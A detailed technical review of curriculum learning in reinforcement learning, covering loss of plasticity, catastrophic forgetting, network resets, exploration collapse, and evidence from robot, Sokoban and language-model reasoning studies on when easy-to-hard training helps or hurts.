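Much longer sequences can reduce a network's general ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks made from ImageNet photos, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart. They scored each network only on its current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not affect the result. According to an earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about what a linear model achieves. PPO agents controlling a simulated ant-like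 robot also got worse as the floor's friction kept changing. A curriculum with three or four stages is far shorter than the ImageNet sequence, though each stage may involve many more updates.

Three changes in the network tend to accompany this decline. In the first, some units stop responding to their input. A common type of unit outputs max(0, wx + b), where x is its input. Suppose x is always between 0 and 1, and a large update sets w = 1 and b = −2. The unit's output and gradient are then zero for every input, so later updates can't reactivate it unless the inputs change.

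The weights also grow. Optimisers such as Adam take steps of roughly the same size however large the weight is, and a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

The third is a fall in the rank of the features, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. Suppose a network's two features are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) in three states. The second feature is always twice the first, so the network's value estimates for those states will be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 whatever output weights it learns. If the true values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, the network can't fit them by changing its output weights alone, and must first change its earlier layers.

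The evidence that these changes cause the decline is uneven. It is fairly direct for weight growth, because penalising large weights substantially reduced the loss of plasticity in the ImageNet experiments. But the same penalty helped Hussing and colleagues' overtrained agents only a little. Resetting inactive units restores the ability to learn, but this may be because a reset also gives the network new random features. Ahn and colleagues cite later work in which inactive units mattered only in plain fully connected networks.

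Low rank is mostly a correlate of poor later learning rather than a cause. The same later work found that the correlation was weak when rewards were sparse. In the study by Igl and colleagues, networks with harmful legacy features used more independent features than healthy ones. InFeR, which tries to preserve rank directly, has had mixed results. When added to behavioural cloning in PPO, it reduced negative transfer from −0.425 to −0.075 on the Easy sequence, but only from −0.608 to −0.462 on the Hard one.

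### A policy that stops exploring

An easy stage can also leave an agent that almost never tries new actions. In the second of the three example rooms, the agent learns to go straight up from the start. Suppose that by the end of that stage it does so with probability 0.9999 and splits the rest equally among the other three moves. In the third room, the key lies just east of the start. The agent will step onto it on its first move about once in 30,000 episodes, whereas an untrained agent that moves at random does so once in four. Each episode lasts at least twelve moves, so the wait would take at least 360,000 of the million moves in that stage.

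Learning from the rare success is slow as well. If z(b) is the score that the policy network gives to action b before turning scores into probabilities, the average policy gradient on it is

π(b) · [Q(b) − V]

where V is the average value of the agent's actions in that state. The factor π(b) makes the gradient 7,500 times smaller for this agent than for the untrained one, even if going east is equally advantageous for both. And until an episode succeeds, the simple policy-gradient method leaves the policy as certain as before.

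Seeing the new room would probably change the agent's action probabilities somewhat, and an agent that picked up the key would already know most of the remaining route. Many algorithms also reward randomness in the agent's actions. SAC does this in its basic objective, which is consistent with its lower negative transfer in the robot-arm tests. But SAC and PPO differ in many other ways, and there is little direct evidence that an easy stage causes this collapse.

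Another failure can look like a lack of exploration. In a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, Nikishin and colleagues had an agent that made no progress, even though about 2% of the episodes in its replay buffer had reached the goal. Its value network had collapsed and couldn't use those successes, but agents with regular resets learned the task. An engineer who suspects that a policy has become too certain could first check the buffer for successes, then increase only the randomness of the actions.

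### Resets and what they cost

A reset replaces some or all of a network's weights with new random ones. Nikishin and colleagues did this at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer, so that the agent could quickly relearn from its past experience. They tested it with SAC, with DrQ (which learns control from images) and with SPR (which learns Atari games from little data). These are averages over the middle half of the scores:

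| Algorithm | What they reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last layer, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, control tasks | Whole network, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, control from images | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped more when the agent made more updates per move. At 32 updates per move, they more than doubled SAC's performance. On tasks the agent already learned well, they caused only brief dips in performance. A full reset removes old features, large weights, inactive units and an overconfident policy all at once, so its success doesn't show which of them had hindered learning.

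Resets work because the agent keeps its replay buffer, and emptying the buffer at each reset did serious harm. In a curriculum, if the buffer has already discarded the data from the first room, a full reset erases the skill learned there and leaves no data from which to relearn it. PPO has no replay buffer, so a full reset erases everything the agent has learned.

Ahn and colleagues avoid this problem with two policy networks. One learns the current task and is reset to random weights before the next. The other learns without interacting with the environment, by copying the first network's finished policy while rehearsing a small set of stored examples from every earlier task. On the Hard sequence with SAC, this combination had a transfer of −0.041 and forgetting of 0.008, both close to ideal.

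But it achieves this by starting every task with random weights, so its transfer is close to zero on the Easy sequence too. An agent trained this way on a curriculum gains nothing from the easy stages when it reaches the hard target. It will at best match direct training limited to the moves it has left.

Partial resets are a compromise. In continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues continually reinitialise a small fraction of the least-used units during ordinary training. The algorithm works as follows:

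1. It keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness, based on how strongly the unit responds and how large its outgoing weights are.
2. At a slow, fixed rate, it picks the units with the lowest usefulness, skipping recently replaced ones.
3. It gives each of these units new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit has no effect on the output until training finds a use for it.

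In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, this kept the network able to learn throughout training. They conclude that sustained learning requires a continuing source of randomness in addition to gradient descent.

Later studies have mostly refined which parts to replace and when. Farias and Jozefiak (*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, 2025) reset a unit only when evidence suggests it has effectively stopped firing, and report better results than competing methods across a range of tasks and networks. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (*Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, 2026) replace individual weights instead of whole units. This worked better than replacing units in small networks and in those that normalise the activations in each layer, and about equally well in other networks. Replacing whole units plausibly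 harms small networks more because they have fewer to spare. These experiments used supervised tasks and address plasticity, so they don't show how much old knowledge each method destroys.

### Whether the same ideas can cure forgetting

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the work on continual backpropagation, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. In the proposed cure, the system learns a separate learning rate for each weight, and most of these rates become tiny so that new examples don't overwrite old knowledge. Continual backpropagation then supplies new units that can learn quickly.

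Restoring plasticity does not by itself preserve memory, and may even damage it. Continual backpropagation chooses which units to replace based on their recent use. Suppose a unit responds only to pictures of the empty room, and the agent moves on to the walled one. If the running average of the unit's usefulness shrinks by 1% per step, it falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its old value within 1,000 steps. The unit then becomes a likely candidate for replacement, although the agent will need that unit if it returns to the empty room.

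So the separate learning rates have to preserve memory. Like EWC's penalty, they act on one weight at a time, so they too depend on the weight axes happening to suit the tasks. In the original two-weight model, freezing the first weight after task A lets training on B solve both tasks. But rotating both inputs by 20 degrees makes all their components positive, so training that lowers the output on B also lowers the output on A, whatever the two learning rates are. The network would then need different features for the two tasks, which the new units could perhaps provide.

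It's also unclear how the system would learn which weights to protect. If an agent never returns to the earlier rooms, it gets no evidence that changing those weights slowly was worthwhile. Training in which old situations recur would provide that evidence, but strictly sequential training does not.

Sutton describes the combination as work for the next couple of years. Khurram Javed, a co-founder of their company, Oak Lab, says it would require training new models from scratch because the learning rates have to develop along with the knowledge. Good evidence supports continual backpropagation as a remedy for loss of plasticity, but testing the claim that the full combination would cure forgetting still requires an experiment that measures both forgetting and loss of plasticity in the same agent.

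## When a curriculum helps

In some environments, an agent trained directly never starts to learn, so a curriculum can be worthwhile even though it can make the agent forget old skills and make new ones harder to learn. The case for a curriculum is strongest when reward is sparse, meaning the agent earns nothing until it completes a long series of correct actions.

### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose an agent makes 20 binary choices per episode and earns a reward of 1 only if all 20 are right. A policy that picks at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. Until the first success, the simple policy-gradient method learns nothing.

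Suppose an engineer builds 20 stages. In the first stage the agent makes only the first choice, in the second it makes the first two, and so on. An agent that has mastered the earlier choices has to guess only the new one, so it succeeds in half its episodes. On average it waits two episodes per stage for its first success, or 40 in all. Learning each choice reliably takes more than one success, as it does in direct training.

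With n choices, the average wait is 2ⁿ episodes for direct training and 2n for the curriculum. With three choices, the waits are 8 and 6 episodes, a difference that would hardly justify the effort of building the stages. A better starting policy also reduces the curriculum's advantage. An agent that already makes each choice correctly 80% of the time gets all 20 choices right about once in 87 episodes, which is often enough for direct training to begin.

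The calculation assumes that the agent retains what it has learned. In the last stage, an agent that still makes each of the 19 earlier choices correctly 99% of the time succeeds in 41% of episodes. At 90% it succeeds in only 7%, and at 50% it is back to one in a million. Forgetting would hurt performance on the target itself, but these stages protect against it because each one still rewards all the earlier choices, a protection the three example rooms lack.

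There are other ways to handle sparse reward. Some methods give the agent a bonus for visiting new states, but Sullivan points out that they assume the agent can and should cover the whole state space, which is impossible even in moderately complex environments. In two-player games, an agent can play against a copy of itself, so every match contains a winning example to learn from. A puzzle or maze has no opponent, so the engineer has to supply the easier problems.

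### Starting near the goal

An engineer can also keep the target's reward and change where episodes begin. In a reverse curriculum, the agent starts one step from the goal, then further back at each stage. In the locked-door room, it could start beside the exit, then just past the door, then in front of the door with the key in hand, and finally at the usual starting square. Each stage adds a short stretch that leads to states where the agent already knows how to succeed.

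In 2017, Florensa and others described a way to generate reverse curricula. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method called R³ that uses a reverse curriculum to train language models to reason. According to the paper, R³ checks only the final answer but has the effect of giving feedback on individual steps.

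Reverse curricula require the engineer to place the agent in chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but often hard with a real robot. They also create what Wołczyk and colleagues call a state coverage gap, so the agent may forget the part of the task it knows before it learns to reach that part regularly. Moving the starting point back in small steps should reduce this risk. If each stage of the 20-choice task adds one choice at the front, the agent still reaches the known part in half its episodes and keeps practising it.

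### A guarantee for small steps

*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves that a curriculum with small steps between stages can greatly reduce the amount of training that guarantees success. The proof applies when all stages share the same states, actions and dynamics, and only the reward changes. The agent stores a separate score for each action in each state and learns by policy gradient, with a bonus for randomness in its choice of actions.

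An earlier analysis by Ding and others had divided this kind of learning into two phases. From an arbitrary starting policy, the number of updates that guarantees success is of the order of S to the power 2S³, where S is the number of states. Once the policy is close enough to optimal, the number grows only like a small fixed power of S. A good curriculum lets the agent skip the slow phase, because the best policy for one stage is already close to optimal for the next. If no reward changes by more than Δ between two stages, keeping the old best policy costs at most

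2Δ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.001, the loss in return is at most 0.2, while rewards of up to 1 per step allow returns of up to 10.

Li and colleagues' algorithm, ROLLIN, starts each stage with the policy from the previous stage and starts some episodes in states which that policy tends to visit. With K stages and S states, its guarantee requires on the order of K × S updates, each using on the order of S³ samples.

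The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent needs a near-optimal policy for the first stage. This is reasonable if, for example, the first goal is where the agent already stands.
- The steps between stages must shrink in proportion to 1/S², so larger environments need many more stages.
- Every state must have some chance of being the starting state, which removes much of the difficulty of exploration.
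- The reward must change gradually. If the reward is 1 at a single goal square and 0 elsewhere, moving the goal by one square gives Δ = 1, and the bound on the cost exceeds the highest possible return.

The last two assumptions mean that the theorem does not really cover sparse-reward tasks, where people most want a curriculum. In Li and colleagues' grid world, the agent also earned a smaller reward for getting close to the goal.

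The figure for direct training is an upper bound, so actual training may need vastly fewer updates. For an environment with 25 states, the bound has more than 43,000 digits. Li and colleagues also note that methods with exploration bonuses have polynomial guarantees without any curriculum.

Their experiments with SAC agents support the simpler exploration argument. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a distant point in a maze, which it could not do without a curriculum. The curriculum was a hand-made path of intermediate goals, and the robot got further when the goals were closer together. After three million steps, one version of the agent had got 82% of the way along the path when each goal was 1/24 of the path from the last, but 38% when the goals were twice as far apart. ROLLIN raised these figures to 92% and 55%.

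In four other tasks, robots had to move at a target speed, which the curriculum raised in ten steps. Direct training already worked here. These are the average returns over eight seeds after one million steps, counting the steps in easier stages:

| Robot | Direct training | Curriculum | Curriculum with ROLLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,212 | 4,032 | 4,129 |
| Hopper | 3,073 | 3,386 | 3,422 |
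| Humanoid | 2,764 | 3,017 | 3,174 |
| Ant | 4,278 | 4,249 | 4,473 |

The standard errors run from about 90 to 240, so most of these differences are small by comparison. The ordinary curriculum probably helped the hopper and made no clear difference to the walker or the ant. The humanoid's result is harder to interpret because its curriculum had, on average, got only about two-thirds of the way to the final speed, so its return may partly reflect an easier target.

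### Speed and forgetting in one theory

Li and colleagues studied only how fast an agent learns the target. Yang and colleagues tried to explain both the speed-up and the forgetting with one model of gradient descent, and concluded that a curriculum can't produce the speed-up without the forgetting.

Their first theorem concerns smooth, bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point, the optimum. The condition number κ is the ratio of the bowl's steepest curvature to its shallowest. A high κ means a long, narrow valley, where gradient descent is slow. Getting from a distance d to within a distance ε of the optimum takes about

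κ · log(d/ε)

steps, up to a constant factor. An easier first stage can save steps if it has a lower κ and its optimum lies near the target's.

Suppose the target has a κ of 100, and training has to go from 100 units away to within 0.01 of its optimum. Direct training takes about 921 steps. A curriculum could start with an easier stage that has a κ of 10 and an optimum one unit from the target's. Getting within 0.1 of that optimum takes about 69 steps, and training on the target from there takes at most 470 more, for a total of at most about 539.

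Theorem 1 requires only that the easier stage have a lower κ and that the two optima be much closer to each other than the starting point is to the target's optimum. These conditions are not quite enough, because the easier stage must also save more steps than it takes. If its κ is 90, both conditions still hold, but that stage alone takes 622 steps and the total comes to about 1,090, which is worse than direct training.

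Theorem 2 uses simpler losses of the form

f_t(θ) = (L_t / 2) ‖θ − θ_t*‖²

Here θ_t* is the optimum for stage t, and the curvature L_t increases from stage to stage. Once training reaches the last optimum, the loss on any earlier stage with a different optimum is above its minimum, so some forgetting is unavoidable in this model.

However, the two theorems do not imply that faster learning requires forgetting. The losses in Theorem 2 curve equally in every direction, so they all have a κ of 1 and don't meet the condition in Theorem 1. The saving in Theorem 1 is greatest when the optima coincide. In the example above, the total would then fall to 299 steps, with no forgetting. Both theorems also assume that each stage has only one optimum. In the two-weight model described earlier, each task had a line of solutions, and the lines crossed at a point that solved both tasks.

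Theorem 3 adds an EWC penalty for the earlier stages. Yang and colleagues say that a penalty strength of λ = 1 can reduce forgetting to zero, but their own formula rules this out. They define forgetting as the average excess loss over all T stages, and rewrite it as

(1/2T) Σ L_t ‖θ − θ_opt‖² + C′

where θ_opt is the average of the stages' optima, weighted by curvature. With λ = 1, training ends at θ_opt and the first term disappears. The constant C′ remains, and it is positive whenever the optima differ.

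In an example with two stages and a single weight, the losses have optima at 1 and 2 and curvatures of 1 and 3. Without EWC, the weight ends at 2 and forgetting is 0.25. With λ = 1, the weight ends at 1.75 and forgetting is 0.1875, which equals C′. EWC reduces forgetting by a quarter but raises the loss on the final stage from 0 to 0.09.

### Small losses on maths problems

Yang and colleagues also measured forgetting in three language models. They trained each model on sets of maths problems one difficulty level at a time, starting with the easiest, and averaged four runs. Their score compares average accuracy at the end of the curriculum with average accuracy just after training on each level. The formula in the paper would make a loss negative, but the results count losses as positive, so the formula has its sign reversed. As a share of the earlier accuracy, the losses were:

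| Model | GSM8K | MATH | cn_k12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 1.1% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

These losses are too small to call catastrophic. The models may have had little to forget, because Yang and colleagues kept the learning rates very low to prevent accuracy from dropping sharply at every level, and training on the hard levels did not consistently improve accuracy on those levels.

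IV-EWC uses the most influential training examples to estimate which weights matter, and weakens the penalty on changing them as the curriculum advances. With the smaller Qwen model on MATH, it turned the 2.4% loss into a gain of 0.75% and raised overall accuracy from 71.9% to 74.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary EWC. In the other eight combinations of model and problem set, IV-EWC changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.1 points.

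The study provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues don't name the training loss or describe any rewards or sampled answers, so the training was probably supervised. They also include no comparison with direct training, so their results can't show whether the curriculum was worth using.

### A puzzle with 16 boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze until every box stands on a goal square. The player can't pull, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) trained networks on individual puzzles that four modern solvers had failed to solve. Some solutions took more than 200 actions, and almost any deviation from them led to failure, so random play would practically never succeed.

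Feng and colleagues' curriculum keeps the walls of the puzzle and removes most of the boxes. It starts with two boxes and two goal squares chosen at random, which even an untrained network can solve with the help of a tree search that looks ahead from each position. In each round, the agent attempts 500 such puzzles and the network trains on what the search found. Feng and colleagues add a box when the success rate has not improved for five rounds. A fixed success threshold would not work, because some selections of boxes and goals have no solution. They warn that adding a box too early can make performance collapse.

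One 16-box puzzle has 14,400 possible starting boards when reduced to two boxes and about 166 million when reduced to eight. As boxes were added, the agent still explored roughly the same number of boards, so it must have been applying what it had learned from smaller versions. The network could already solve the full puzzle after the 13-box stage. Within 24 hours, the method solved four of the six test puzzles. Sokolution, a specialised solver, solved one of those four in an hour and none of the others, though it did not have the five graphics processors the networks used.

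As the number of boxes grew, the networks gradually got worse at puzzles with few boxes. Each round of training used only data from that round, so later rounds did nothing to maintain the old skills. The forgetting didn't matter for solving one particular puzzle, which was the goal, but it would matter for a general Sokoban player. Feng and colleagues report no run of direct training. Such a run would probably have learned nothing, because a first success would be so unlikely.

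### Comparing shapes

Direct training can also stall when rewards are frequent. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design* (Solbach and Tsotsos, 2025), an agent looked at two three-dimensional shapes in a virtual room and had to decide whether they were the same. It received a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that guesses is right half the time, but it learns little from those rewards until it looks from a useful position and can compare the shapes.

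The target combined three levels of complexity with three rotations between the shapes: 0°, 90° and 180°. Solbach and Tsotsos trained PPO on a random mixture of all these from the start, and compared it with two 13-lesson curricula that ended with the same mixture. One went from simple to complex shapes and from small to large rotations. The other took its order from human accuracy on the task, and so began the medium and hard shapes at 90°. Accuracy depended heavily on how many viewing positions the agent could choose from:

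| Viewing positions | Random mixture | Intuitive curriculum | Curriculum based on human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.1% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| 12 | about 50% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 24 | about 50% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| 48 | about 50% | 0% | 78.6% |
| 72 or 96 | about 50% | 0% | 50% |

Direct training worked with six positions, and the curricula added only two or three points. With 12 or 24 positions, only the curricula worked. The successful agents relied on a few positions with a clear view of both shapes, so the early lessons may have helped mainly by leading them to those positions. No method worked when the agent could move freely.

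The comparison has two weaknesses. Solbach and Tsotsos trained each configuration 12 times but left out runs that failed because of a bad random start or catastrophic forgetting, and they don't report how many runs they excluded. The averages therefore show how well the curricula work when training succeeds, but not how often it succeeds. They also stopped a run once its reward had levelled off for five million episodes, so the agents did not all train for the same number of episodes.

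Forgetting hurt performance in this study because the target included every earlier lesson. In one run with the intuitive curriculum, after 18 million episodes, the average reward suddenly fell to zero, which is what an agent would earn by guessing.

### Fading out the easy problems

An engineer also has to decide how long to keep the easy tasks. Parashar, Gui and colleagues studied this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), using small language models and trivial, easy, medium and hard problems. They trained the models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. If all the answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

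Their method, E2H Reasoner, changes the mixture of problems gradually. In the main version, the probability of choosing level k at step t of T is proportional to

exp(−(x − (k − 1))² / 2σ²), where x = 3(t/T)^β

The mix of training problems follows a bell curve whose center, x, moves from 0 to 3 across the four difficulty levels. σ controls the curve's width, and β controls how soon it leaves the easy levels. With both at 0.5, training starts with 88% trivial problems and 12% easy ones. A quarter of the way through, the mix is almost evenly split between easy and medium, with 1% trivial. Training ends with 88% hard problems and 12% medium ones.

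These scores are for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on hard problems. In Blocksworld the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and in Countdown it combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Hard problems only | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| All levels, mixed evenly | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
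| One level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| E2H Reasoner, best of three settings | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.7% |

The Blocksworld column fits the exploration argument closely. The untrained model solved no hard problems, so training on hard problems alone taught it nothing. On MATH, the untrained model could already solve some hard problems, and training on those alone more than doubled its score. Adding easier problems still helped on MATH, but the order of the problems changed the score by only two or three points.

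The evidence for gradual fading is weaker than it looks in the last row, because Parashar and colleagues report the best of three settings for each task. On hard Blocksworld problems, the three settings scored 32.9%, 10.5% and 2.0%, and a different setting was best for Countdown. Averaged over all three settings, E2H Reasoner scored 15% on Blocksworld, 26% on Countdown and 48% on MATH. That is better than even mixing on Countdown and MATH but worse on Blocksworld.

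A second version, with a gentler schedule based on a cosine curve, failed completely on hard Blocksworld problems. Parashar and colleagues attribute this to too much time on easy problems, which can teach a model shortcuts that don't work on hard ones. The same schedule's score on medium Blocksworld problems rose from 15.5% to 96.4% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

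Training on one difficulty level at a time caused clear forgetting. The model ended with 46% on trivial Blocksworld problems and 58% on trivial Countdown problems, compared with 98% and 96% from mixing the levels evenly. But on hard Countdown problems, training on one level at a time scored 13 points higher than mixing them evenly. The model trained with E2H Reasoner scored about 98% on the trivial problems in both tasks, although the method had almost stopped using them long before training ended.

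Parashar and colleagues also offer a proof that a curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training, but the proof assumes much of its conclusion. They suppose that direct training needs m times as many samples as the curriculum's final stage, with m greater than 1. In their example, the two earlier stages together need 0.77 times as many samples as the final one, so the curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training if m is above 1.77. The proof gives no way to find m for a real task.

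### Conditions for success

The largest gains came where direct training stalled because the agent received little or no useful reward. With the walking robots and the six viewing positions, direct training worked and the gains were small or absent. Before building a curriculum, an engineer can check whether reward is too rare by running the starting policy in the target environment and counting successes. If it never succeeds in 3,000 episodes, the true success rate is probably below one in 1,000.

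The starting policy also has to succeed some of the time in the first stage, and each later stage has to be easy enough for an agent that has finished the previous one to learn. An untrained Sokoban network could start learning with two boxes, and training with 13 boxes prepared it for 16. The maze robot got less than half as far when the gaps between its goals doubled.

A curriculum helps only if what the agent learns in the easy stages is useful in the target task. The target may contain the earlier tasks, as with the 20 choices, so that the agent keeps practising them. It may instead require the same knowledge in a new form, as when later Sokoban puzzles have more boxes. In that case, the agent can lose its ability to do the easy tasks while it improves at the hard one.

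The pace has to suit the task as well. An agent that moves on too early can't solve the next stage, and one that stays too long may learn habits that fail later. The settings that worked best for Blocksworld were poor for Countdown, and no rule in these studies predicts the right pace, so engineers usually have to find it by trial and error.

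## When training on the target alone does better

A curriculum takes training steps away from the target environment. When direct training makes progress, the curriculum does better only if the agent learns more about the target from the steps in easier environments than it would have from the same number of steps in the target.

### Transfer minus cost

Suppose an engineer has a budget of 10 million training steps. Direct training scores 0.60 on the target after 6 million steps and 0.78 after all 10 million. A curriculum that spends 4 million steps on easier environments and then 6 million on the target scores 0.70.

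Let D(n) be the score of direct training after n steps, and let C be the final score of a curriculum that spends E of its B steps on easier environments. The difference between the two schedules is

C − D(B) = [C − D(B − E)] − [D(B) − D(B − E)]

The first bracket is the transfer, or how much the easier environments helped an agent that got 6 million steps in the target, which is 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10. The second is how much direct training gained from the 4 million additional target steps that the curriculum used on other environments, which is 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. The net result is −0.08. As in the earlier comparison of equal practice with equal budgets, the curriculum does worse than direct training even though the easier environments helped the agent.

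The score a curriculum gives up by training less on the target depends only on the learning curve of direct training. If direct training had already reached 0.76 after 6 million steps, the curriculum would give up 0.02, and a transfer of 0.10 would put it 0.08 ahead. If direct training scores zero throughout, the curriculum gives up nothing. This was the case in the Blocksworld tests by Parashar and colleagues, where training on 12,800 hard problems achieved nothing, so a curriculum lost nothing by using only 3,580 of them.

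The curriculum also uses less computation if steps in the easier environments take less than steps in the target. If they take a fifth as much, 4 million of them use as much computation as 800,000 steps in the target. Direct training with the same total computation would get 6.8 million steps and, assuming its score rises evenly from 6 to 10 million steps, reach about 0.64, which is below the curriculum's score.

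One direct run can supply both D(6 million) and D(10 million) if the engineer tests the agent at both points. But many training programs lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so the score partway through may be worse than that of a run planned to stop there. That would make both the transfer and the loss from training less on the target look larger than they are, but it wouldn't change the net result.

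### From forgetting to a worse score

Forgetting can explain why a curriculum does worse than direct training only if three conditions hold, any of which can be false: the agent has lost skills from the easier stages, the target requires those skills, and the agent cannot relearn them with little training on the target.

Some agents keep their old skills even under sequential training. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems one difficulty level at a time, from one inference step to five. A Llama model with one billion parameters solved 62% of the three-step problems before training and 99% at the end, although the model had moved on to four- and five-step problems by then. Solving a five-step problem probably uses most of the skills that a three-step one requires.

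In other cases the agent forgets a skill that the target doesn't need. In the bachelor's thesis *Multi-Task Simulation for Evaluating Generalization under Dynamic Task Execution*, Georgieva (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in every direction on flat ground and then to cross gaps, where the commands were mostly to go forward. The robot then failed in 75% of episodes when it returned to the flat-ground task. But it crossed the gaps in 90% of episodes, whereas training on gaps from the start had produced poor walking, so the curriculum was a reasonable choice despite severe forgetting.

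A target that needs a skill usually rewards it too, so the agent has a chance to relearn it. The more often the agent still succeeds, the faster it relearns. In the earlier example of 20 choices in a row, an agent that guesses the last choice and makes each of the other 19 correctly with probability 0.9 succeeds in about 7% of its episodes, which is enough to learn from. If the probability falls to 0.7, it succeeds only about once in 1,750 episodes. Moderate forgetting may therefore require only a short period of relearning, while severe forgetting can leave the agent no better off than one starting directly on the target.

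Even if all three conditions hold, forgetting has a limited effect. An agent that had lost every trace of the easier stages would be equivalent to a new agent with 6 million steps left and would score 0.60. Its transfer would be zero, and its whole shortfall of 0.18 would come from the steps used on the easier stages. The agent would score below 0.60 only if it had a further handicap, such as a bad habit or a network that no longer learns well.

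An engineer can test whether forgetting was decisive by rerunning the curriculum while still training on some of the easier environments. In the example, forgetting would explain the loss if this raised the score from 0.70 to 0.80. If the score stayed at 0.70, the cause would probably be something else, although rehearsal also leaves fewer training steps for the target.

### Rules that work only in the easy stage

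An easy stage can reward a rule that fails later. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, studied this kind of problem in a family of games whose best moves are known exactly. An attacker tries to get a piece to the top of a board with K levels. Each turn, the attacker splits the pieces into two groups, the defender destroys one group, and every piece in the other moves up a level.

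A piece with d levels left to climb is worth 2⁻ᵈ, which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random. The potential is the total value of all the pieces. If it starts below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the more valuable group each turn, but a potential close to 1 leaves little room for mistakes. A higher K makes the game longer and the feedback rarer.

If all the pieces start on the bottom level, they stay on the same level as each other, and the defender can win by destroying the larger group. This rule fails when pieces are on different levels. Suppose one group is a single piece one level from the top, worth 1/2, and the other is three pieces with three levels to go, worth 3/8 in total. A defender that counts pieces destroys the three, and the single piece reaches the top. An agent trained only on boards where all the pieces are on the same level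 would have no reason to learn anything better than counting.

Raghu and colleagues found that training a defender on a small K and then on a larger one improved its play when the potential was low, but when the potential was high, "the learning interferes catastrophically". A piece's value depends only on its distance from the top, whatever K is, so the two stages don't call for conflicting moves. The interference more likely came from the network's approximation of this rule. The short game has no pieces far from the top, so training on it didn't teach the network to value them correctly. A rough approximation is good enough only when the potential is low.

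This evidence is suggestive at best. The experiment takes up one paragraph of an appendix, which describes the result both as catastrophic forgetting and as a failure of transfer, so it is hard to tell whether the defender ended up worse at the long game than it would have been with direct training.

Two other experiments with the same games support the idea that easy training can be too narrow. In the first, Raghu and colleagues trained defenders at different potentials and tested them all at 0.99, and those trained on harder games did better. In the second, defenders trained only on an easy set of starting positions, most of which were very similar, did much worse on other positions.

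Language models can also learn bad habits from easy stages. In *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 Stanford coursework report, Fengzhou Li trained a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown using RLOO, a method closely related to GRPO. One run spent 50 steps on problems with three numbers, then 50 on a mixture of three-number and four-number problems. At step 69, the model reached its length limit without giving an answer in 22% of its attempts, compared with 0.9% for the final model from a run without a curriculum.

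Li's explanation is that the easy stage taught the model to keep trying until something worked, which is a bad strategy for problems it can't solve. The habit didn't last, and by step 100 the figure had fallen to 2.9%. The model's accuracy was then 56.2%, compared with 53.0% without a curriculum. A comparison at step 69 could have made the curriculum look much worse than it was.

### An adaptive curriculum that lost

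Fengzhou Li also tried an adaptive curriculum, which chose problems according to the model's current success rate p on each one. Like GRPO, RLOO learns nothing from a problem if all the sampled answers earn the same reward, so the curriculum gave each problem a weight of

0.05 + p(1 − p)

which is highest when the model succeeds half the time. A problem with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.30, so the model sees it six times as often as one that it always solves.

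Accuracy fell from 53.0% without a curriculum to 39.3% with one. On three-number problems, it fell from 74.2% to 54.9%. Li concludes that the model forgot the easy problems because it was no longer being trained on them, and that a curriculum in this kind of training helps mainly through which problems it keeps in the training mixture, rather than the order in which it presents them.

The explanation is plausible, but there are reasons to doubt it. Accuracy on four-number problems also fell, from 33.4% to 24.8%, although the curriculum should have favoured many of them. The adaptive curriculum may also have been almost the same as random sampling. It gave problems the model had not yet seen a weight of 4, at least 13 times that of any other problem, and the run drew only 12,800 problems. If the collection was much larger than that, nearly every draw was a new problem. Li doesn't give the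 size of the collection, but does say that early training was close to uniform.

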